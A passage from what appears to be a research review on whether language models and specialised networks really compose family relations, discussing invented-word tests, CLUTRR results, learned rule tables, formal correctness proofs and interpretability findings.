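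One failure suggests what goes wrong. Adam and Kevin are married, Iris is Kevin's parent, and the question is how Adam is related to Iris. All four models answered "son-in-law" when the question used ordinary words, but three answered "husband" when it used invented words. Adam is Kevin's husband, so these three models apparently interpreted the word for marriage correctly but gave Adam's relation to the wrong person. The fourth, Gemma 4 26B, answered "brother-in-law".

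The reasoning budget nearly removed the gap, mainly because the models got better at the version with invented words. With a budget of only 32 tokens, however, all four models were less accurate on invented words than with reasoning switched off. The limit may have cut them off partway through their working, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that a little reasoning is worse than none.

In Pashby's original no-reasoning runs, the reasoning mode was off, but about 40% of the answers from the two models with the largest gaps ran over several lines, so these models could have been reasoning in the answer itself. Pashby reran both with a limit of 16 tokens, and the table shows the new scores. The other two models had already given one-line answers.

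### What else differs between the two versions

The two versions differ in more than vocabulary. The invented prompt is longer because it includes definitions, and its facts use a different grammar, in which the order of the names in brackets shows who is the parent. The facts can also come in a different order. If the program shuffles both versions at random, that should add noise without favouring either one, but the length and grammar always put the invented version at a disadvantage. A tester could separate these effects from that of vocabulary by adding a third version that uses the same notation and definitions with an English word, such as "parent(Ben, Eric)".

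Invalid answers are a problem mainly for Qwen3.8-27B. Pashby counted any answer outside the fifteen permitted terms as wrong, including "grandchild" where the list had "grandson". The model gave a permitted answer to 394 of the ordinary questions but only 253 of the invented ones. Counting only permitted answers, it was right on 82% of the ordinary questions and 57% of the invented ones, a gap of about 25 points rather than 36. This comparison isn't quite fair either, because the two groups of answers cover different families. The other three models nearly always gave permitted answers, so their gaps need another explanation.

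A follow-up experiment suggests that much of the difficulty is in finding the right English word. Pashby added unrelated people to the families and asked two of the models, still without reasoning, to answer in one of three formats.

| Model and version | No list of answers | List of the 15 terms | Terms coded as letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, ordinary | 92.0% | 95.6% | 99.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B, invented | 56.4% | 91.6% | 99.0% |
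| Qwen3.8-27B, ordinary | 61.2% | 78.8% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, invented | 49.6% | 88.6% | 89.0% |

Listing the fifteen terms in the prompt raised both models' accuracy on the invented words by 35 points or more. Guessing from the list would score only about 7%, so the models must already have been able to work out most of the relations. With the list, Qwen3.8-27B did better on the invented words than on the ordinary ones. Because the gap between ordinary and invented words changes this much with the answer format, it can't reflect a fixed limit on what the model can compose.

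Pashby concludes only that the models' success at kinship problems depends on how the problem is put. They might still have a general rule for composing relations but apply it only after translating the facts into familiar terms. Gemma 4 26B's scores fit this idea. If it composed relations as well as it does in English, but translated each of two facts correctly only 85% of the time, its accuracy would fall from 97% to about 70%, as it did. On this account, reasoning helps because the model can write the translation down. Pashby told models not to translate, but they did so anyway.

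Memorised phrases would explain the results just as well, though. A model that had stored "a parent's sister is an aunt" as a piece of English would also have to translate first and do better if it could write before answering. With only two facts, as in Julia's case, a memorised chain and a composition rule are the same thing. The tests with invented words show that the models' knowledge of kinship is tied to English words, at least when they have to answer at once. Testing whether that knowledge consists of rules would require invented words in chains of eight or ten relations.

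### Why the same kind of model scores near 100% here and far lower on CLUTRR

Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-Max scored 98% in ordinary words without writing out any steps. In *Reason Popper-ly*, published two months earlier, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out their reasoning but fell to 60% or less on CLUTRR's longest chains. The tests differ in chain length, labels and prose, and GPT-5's results show roughly how much each difference matters.

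| GPT-5 with reasoning | Chain length | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous questions | 2–8 | one plain sentence per fact | 99.2% |
| Full sample of 264 | 2–8 | one plain sentence per fact | 91.7% |
| Public test file | 2–10 | crowd-written stories | 73.2% |

Chain length may explain part of the difference, because Pashby's chains are short. An aunt takes two facts, and a cousin or a great-aunt takes three. But length can't explain all of it, since GPT-5.4 got only 89% on CLUTRR chains of two and three relations. Length also can't explain much of the drop from 92% to 73% between the last two rows. Chains of nine and ten relations make up only about two ninths of the public test file, so GPT-5 would have to get more than nine out of ten of them wrong for them to account for the whole drop.

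Labels account for the seven- or eight-point difference between the first two rows. Pashby's test largely avoids this problem because its fifteen answers didn't include parents or siblings, the relations that CLUTRR's two most troublesome rules produce.

The remaining factor, the prose, is probably the largest. Plain input looks like an example in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), where Michael has a son called John and John has a sister named Elizabeth, so Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. In a CLUTRR story, the same facts might be spread over a birthday party and a shopping trip, and some stories state the wrong facts. If 2.3% of the pieces are faulty, as estimated earlier, about 13% of stories made of six single-relation pieces contain at least one faulty piece. These errors alone could account for a good part of GPT-5's missing 18 points.

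Smaller models lose even more accuracy when they have to read the relations from prose. Before any training on the task, the language model that reads the stories for Mohsenvand's network identified 88.6% of the stated relations correctly, but it also reported a relation for 31% of the pairs of people whom the story doesn't connect. The network is almost perfect on the true graphs, but with these readings it was right on only 34.6% of the test stories, hardly better than the language model reasoning step by step by itself. Accuracy reached the 64.6% mentioned earlier only after Mohsenvand trained the reading step on the final answers.

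The rows for GPT-5 come from different questions, prompts and effort settings, so exactly how much of the effect comes from labels and how much from prose is uncertain. A tester could settle this by writing the same chains as crowd-written stories, as plain sentences and in invented words, giving all three versions to one model, and scoring the ambiguous questions separately at each chain length.

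## Looking for rules inside the trained network

A network can get nearly every answer right with a faulty set of rules. Mohsenvand's final network learned CLUTRR's whole rule table, but an earlier version learned the 62 true rules along with 58 to 72 false ones. After training on lengths 2 to 4, the earlier version still answered 97.5% to 98.8% of the test stories correctly. The final version, with no false rules, scored 99.1%, which is only about four more stories out of 1,048 than the earlier version's best run.

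When the faulty version was trained on lengths 2 and 3 instead, it learned about as many false rules but scored only 78% to 81%. The effect on the score apparently depends on which false rules a network has and how often the test stories trigger them. A test can reveal a false rule only if some question depends on it, and no test covers more than a tiny fraction of the long chains.

Looking inside a trained network can answer some questions that test scores can't. If the network's design includes a rule table, researchers can compare the learned table with the true one. If the network is simple enough, a program can prove that it gives the right answer for every possible input. Ordinary transformers have no rule table, so researchers trace where intermediate results appear and test what happens when they change those results.

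### A network with a readable rule table

Mohsenvand's network stores a yes-or-no entry for each of the 20 relations between every ordered pair of people. It also has a switch for each of the 8,000 possible rules.

The starting entries for Jim's story record that Boyd is Jim's father, Frank is Boyd's brother and Brett is Frank's father. On each pass, the network tries every other person as a link between each pair of people. On the first pass, Boyd links Jim to Frank, which makes Frank Jim's uncle, and Frank links Boyd to Brett, which makes Brett Boyd's father. On the second pass, Boyd links Jim to Brett, and "father, father" gives "grandfather". Frank also links Jim to Brett, but this adds nothing because no rule covers an uncle's father.

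Edge Transformers instead give every possible middle person a weight and blend the results. Mohsenvand found that these soft weights cause trouble on large inputs. The weight on the right candidate shrinks as more candidates compete with it. Small errors in the stored numbers also build up from pass to pass, while yes-or-no entries avoid this build-up. Both versions were tested on a simpler task, deciding which of two people is older from a list of comparisons. With 256 facts, accuracy fell to 71% for the version that carried real numbers between passes, while the yes-or-no version stayed perfect.

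Yes-or-no tests are hard to train because a small change in a weight usually doesn't change any answer. Mohsenvand therefore computes the answers with the yes-or-no tests but adjusts the weights as if each test were a smooth curve.

For CLUTRR, the final version learns its table in a single pass over only the two-relation stories, then keeps it fixed. In all six runs, three on each standard length split, the table contained exactly the benchmark's 62 rules. After training on the 2–4 split, the network correctly answered all 826 test stories of five to ten relations.

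This is very good evidence that the network contains the rules, but weaker evidence that it discovered them, because the two-relation stories list nearly all of the table.

The test stories also influenced the design. Mohsenvand scored four earlier versions on them before settling on the final one:

| Version | False rules, trained on 2–4 | Accuracy | False rules, trained on 2–3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
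| First | 7,938 | 6.7% | – | – |
| Second | 58–72 | 97.5–98.8% | 65–73 | 78.1–80.8% |
| Third | 89–111 | 46.6–62.9% | 10–15 | 95.5–98.7% |
| Fourth | 0 | 99.1% | 0 | 99.2–99.4% |
| Final | 0 | 99.1% | 0 | 99.4% |

The perfect score on long chains is therefore not an independent test of the training method, because Mohsenvand knew which earlier methods had failed on the same stories. The match with the 62 rules is less affected by this, since anyone can check it in the weights. Running the final method unchanged on a benchmark with other rules, such as GraphLog, would show how much its success depends on choices that happened to suit CLUTRR.

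### Proving a network right at every size

Mohsenvand went further on an easier family task, proving that trained networks always answer correctly. The input is a list of sentences such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker", and the question is whether one person is another's ancestor. A frozen language model identifies the parent in each sentence. The network then learns to chain the statements together, with only yes-or-no answers to train on.

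After training on lists of at most 16 statements, the network correctly answered every test question about lists of up to 1,000 statements in all six runs that used a 7-billion-parameter reader. The language model by itself got 44% right at 1,000 statements, where guessing would get 50%. But a perfect score at 1,000 doesn't guarantee one at 2,000. That guarantee requires a proof, which is possible because the network keeps only three yes-or-no entries per pair, so a program can list every situation a pair can be in and what the network does in each.

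One part of the proof shows that the network never wrongly answers yes. Suppose the question is whether X is an ancestor of Y, and the true answer is no. The people in the list then fall into two groups. The first is X and X's descendants, and the second is everyone else, including Y. No statement makes someone in the first group the parent of someone in the second, because that child would be a descendant of X. Every such family, however large, therefore maps onto one small template that contains each kind of person and statement. The network can only add entries, so it can't mark anything for a pair of people in the family that it doesn't also mark for the matching pair in the template. If it answers no on the template, it therefore answers no on all these families.

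The other part shows that the network finds every true ancestor in time. The program looks for a set of entries such that, if both halves of a chain have them, the whole chain has them one pass later. The length of chain the network can handle then doubles with every pass, so a chain of 1,000 statements needs ten doublings and a small fixed number of extra passes.

Mohsenvand ran these checks on 28 trained networks, including three for the age task. All 23 that had learned their task passed, and the other five failed. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, confirmed the result for nine of the networks. The basic halving argument covered only 21 of the 23, and Mohsenvand extended it three times after seeing which networks it missed. That would be a serious problem for a statistical test, but it matters less here because each extension must itself be a valid proof. The proofs assume that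 the language model reads the sentences correctly, that nobody is their own ancestor and that the question names two different people.

The checks found faults that ordinary testing could easily miss. One network that failed was the ancestor network described earlier, which needs two passes for every statement in the chain. With the planned number of passes, it was wrong on only four of 3,000 random contexts, so it would have scored 99.9% on a random test. But it needs 96 passes for a chain of 48 statements, and the plan allows only ten.

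The 20 successful ancestor networks did not all learn the same relation, though no normal test question would reveal the difference. When asked whether a person is their own ancestor, six always answer yes, 13 answer yes only if that person also appears in a statement, and one always answers no.

### A good rule table with a false reading

The proofs don't cover CLUTRR's crowd-written stories, where most errors come from extracting relations from the text. When the network took the relations extracted by a frozen language model as yes-or-no entries, it got only 34.6% of the stories right, largely because the language model produced many relations between people whom the story doesn't connect. The rules combine these false entries with true ones, which spreads the errors to other pairs of people. Yes-or-no entries also don't distinguish doubtful relations from certain ones.

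Mohsenvand then had the network use the model's probabilities. The network multiplies the probabilities of the facts in each derivation, as DSR-LM does, and takes its answer from the most probable derivation, so high-probability readings can outweigh a low-probability one. This raised accuracy to 56.5% without further training.

The last step was to train a single layer of 75,285 weights to map the language model's internal state to one of the 20 relations or "nothing stated". This layer was trained on the answers to the training stories, while the language model and the rule table stayed fixed. Accuracy rose to 64.6%. On the 2–3 split it reached 66.6%, compared with 61.0% for DSR-LM.

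But this reader, like the trained one that Stein and colleagues examined, outputs false facts that lead to the right answer. It labels only 76.5% to 79.1% of the stated relations correctly, compared with 88.6% for the language model. It also outputs relation words that no story states, using them as codes that the rule table turns into right answers. In an invented example, the reader might label a certain kind of sentence "mother-in-law", and the table might turn "mother-in-law, son" into "brother", so the answer could be right even though both steps were false.

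The network in these experiments learned its rule table from the language model's imperfect readings, and the table differed slightly from the true one. It had 74 to 81 rules across six runs, and it included all 62 true rules in only three of them. In CLUTRR's own table, a relation that never appears in a story can't be combined with anything, so the codes probably work through the false rules.

Even an exact table wouldn't prevent the problem. If a reader mistook Frank for Boyd's sister, the true rules would still imply that Brett is Boyd's father and Jim's grandfather, so the answer would be right even though the reasoning included a false relation.

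Two further results suggest that the reader and the table had adapted to each other. When Mohsenvand trained new tables on the trained reader's output, they had 80 to 113 rules and none matched the benchmark's table. When the network treated that output as yes-or-no entries, it scored 33.5%, slightly worse than with the original readings. A correct rule table alone therefore does not show that a system reasons correctly about a story.

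### How an ordinary transformer combines two facts

An ordinary transformer has no rule table to read, so researchers have to work out what its layers do. Wang, Yue and colleagues made an influential early attempt in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024). They trained a small transformer on random facts with the same form as "Jim's father is Boyd" and "Boyd's brother is Frank", and on some two-step combinations, such as "Jim's father's brother is Frank". The model had to recall the facts from memory rather than read them in a story. Because the answer was a person, it had to follow a path from one person to another but never had to work out that a father's brother is an uncle.

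The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, when it could answer at most 9% of new combinations. After roughly 50 times as much training, it answered almost all of them. This delay between memorising and generalising is called grokking. But the new combinations used only facts that had appeared in other combinations during training. On combinations of facts that the model had learned only individually, its accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

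Wang and colleagues used two techniques to find out why. They used the logit lens to translate the network's state at a middle layer into a word, as if that layer were the last. They used causal tracing to replace a state with one from a different question and check whether the answer changed. They found that the lower layers look up the first fact and arrive at Boyd, then the upper layers look up Boyd's brother. The upper layers need their own copy of the second fact, which they acquire only if that fact was the second step of a training example. A fact learned only in isolation is stored only in the lower layers, where the second step can't use it. Lake and Baroni's networks had a similar problem with "jump", which they could carry out as a single command but couldn't combine with other words.

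The same limit could affect family-relation tests, because a transformer also has to store its composition rules in particular layers. If the training examples used a rule only in early reasoning steps, the later layers might have no copy of it when a long chain requires it at a later step.

Grokking, a late jump in accuracy, is not enough to show that a model has switched from memory to rules. *Grokked Transformers* suggests that the model mostly memorised before it grokked. But the later *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), which studied transformers that reuse their layers, found that grokked and non-grokked models followed the same reasoning path on familiar kinds of facts. It also found that a grokked model doesn't necessarily use the generalising mechanism.

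### Using the same layers again

If the problem is that each layer has its own memory, running the same layers several times could fix it. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the same kind of two-step questions. A transformer that passed its input through four layers twice learned to combine facts that had never been combined in training. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does the same amount of computation, never did. It often found the middle person for these facts but failed at the second step, as the 2024 explanation predicts.

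Kohli and colleagues also trained models on longer chains. One model needed more than 1.3 million training updates to learn chains of up to four facts, then learned chains of up to 19 with few additional updates. They take this as a sign that the hard part was discovering the rule. After training on chains of up to 12 facts, their best models could handle chains of 19 if they were allowed more passes than in training, but accuracy fell again with too many passes. Mohsenvand's ancestor networks avoid this problem because their entries stop changing once there is nothing left to derive.

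In *DiscoLoop* (2026), a looped transformer still made mistakes on unfamiliar combinations, even though it found the middle person on the first pass and used the second pass for the second step. The paper attributes part of the failure to how the network represents that person. After the first pass, its internal description of Boyd differs from the one it gets when Boyd's name is in the input, so the second pass may not look up the right facts.

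A model can score better on unfamiliar combinations without learning to take two steps. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes an earlier method that uses an unlooped transformer and adds training examples in which each middle person maps to themselves. The model could then handle unfamiliar combinations, but the method's inventors attributed the gain to a direct shortcut from the first person to the answer.

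### Family relations as matrices

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, looked for composition rules in transformers trained on facts about families. They invented 1,000 families of ten people and wrote 36 facts about each family, using the relations husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister. For half of the families, they left out the father and mother facts. A model could infer the missing facts from those about sons, daughters and marriages if it had learned from the complete families how the relations fit together.

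All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly, but they differed greatly on the missing parents. Every model did badly without enough weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. With more weight decay, some models got almost every missing parent right, but others still failed. Kim and colleagues then compared a model that scored above 98% with one that scored below 40%.

For each relation, the researchers fitted a matrix that scores whether the relation holds between two people, based on the model's internal representations of them. In the successful model's middle layers, these matrices identified the right person more than 95% of the time, compared with one third by chance. Multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gave a matrix that worked for "father", because a mother's husband is the father in these families. Transposing the "husband" matrix (swapping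 its rows and columns) gave a matrix that worked for "wife". Neither operation worked in the unsuccessful model.

This is the closest thing to composition rules that any of these studies found in an ordinary transformer. But the researchers fitted the matrices themselves, so the result shows that the model's representations of people are arranged so that multiplication works, not that the model does the multiplication. An editing experiment gives some evidence that the arrangement matters. When the researchers retrained each model to give a woman a different husband, the successful model usually updated the related facts about his wife and children too. The unsuccessful model almost never did, and it also changed more unrelated facts.

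The families are also very uniform. The numbers of people and facts fit a single tree shape, in which each of three couples has one son and one daughter. A model could have learned the positions in that tree, much as Hinton's hidden units encoded generation and branch, without learning rules that would work in a differently shaped family.

*Relational Composition as Parallel Transport* (2026) builds matrices into the model and tests it on more varied families. The model learns a matrix for each relation in a CLUTRR graph and multiplies the matrices along the chain. After training on chains of length 2 and 3, it averaged 84.8% on lengths 4 to 10. An ordinary transformer given the same input averaged 43.6%, although it had fitted 94.2% of its training data. Multiplication has an advantage over a rule table because the product is the same however the relations are grouped, and intermediate results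 don't need names. But the designer supplied the procedure for composing relations, as with the other specialised models.

### Following a family story through the layers

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* looked inside language models as they processed CLUTRR stories written in plain sentences. Each story ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", so the model had to give the answer as its next word, without writing out any reasoning first.

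The logit lens showed family words from about two thirds of the way through every pretrained model. In some of the larger models, the right answer appeared several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones, as expected if longer chains took more steps. The lens also revealed correct answers that a normal test would have missed. At one middle layer, Phi-4-Reasoning's most likely word was correct for up to half of the ten-relation stories, but by the last layer this had fallen to 10%, often because the most likely output was instead a fill-in-the-blank line.

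The researchers then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, using numbered people so that the models couldn't rely on names. All the models learned to solve unseen combinations of relations at the lengths they had trained on. To trace information about a relation, the researchers swapped one relation word and copied internal states between the two versions of the story. The information moved into the later family words before reaching the end of the story, which suggests that the models were combining relations while processing the story, before the question appeared.

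The models that worked most visibly in steps generalised less well to longer chains. These models, in which training could change every weight, spread the work over more layers and took longer on harder stories. After training on chains of 2 to 10 relations, their accuracy fell on chains of 11 to 15, while models trained with only limited changes to the attention layers kept their accuracy. The researchers suggest that the fully trained models had no layers left for longer chains because they already used all of them for the familiar lengths.

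Siblings may partly explain the success on long chains. CLUTRR's families span three generations, so a chain of 15 relations has to include many brothers and sisters, and the trained models generally gave these less attention than fathers and uncles. Skipping a sibling often doesn't change the answer, because five of the seven gender-neutral rules in CLUTRR's table that take a sibling as input leave the other relation unchanged. For example, a sibling's parent is one's own parent, and a child's sibling is another child.

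*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) shows how much such regularities can matter, though its tests don't involve family relations. Transformers that answered directly got 70% to 100% of new combinations right in some settings and almost none in others, even with only two steps. They did well when the training and test data contained different combinations with the same effect, or when some steps changed nothing. Models that wrote out their steps were more reliable, but their accuracy still varied a good deal.

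*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) describes a mechanism that could produce results like these. A model can learn that two pieces of input are interchangeable because they had the same effect in training, and substitute one for the other in a new combination. The substitution works only to the extent that the training examples cover the pieces involved. To generalise further, the model needs another mechanism, such as applying the same operation at every step.

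Kinship offers many such substitutions, so a transformer could solve a lot of unseen chains without a general procedure for composing relations. A tester could check this by comparing the model's accuracy on chains of equal length with many siblings and with few. A model that composes relations by rule should do about equally well on both, while one that mainly skips siblings should do worse on the chains with few.
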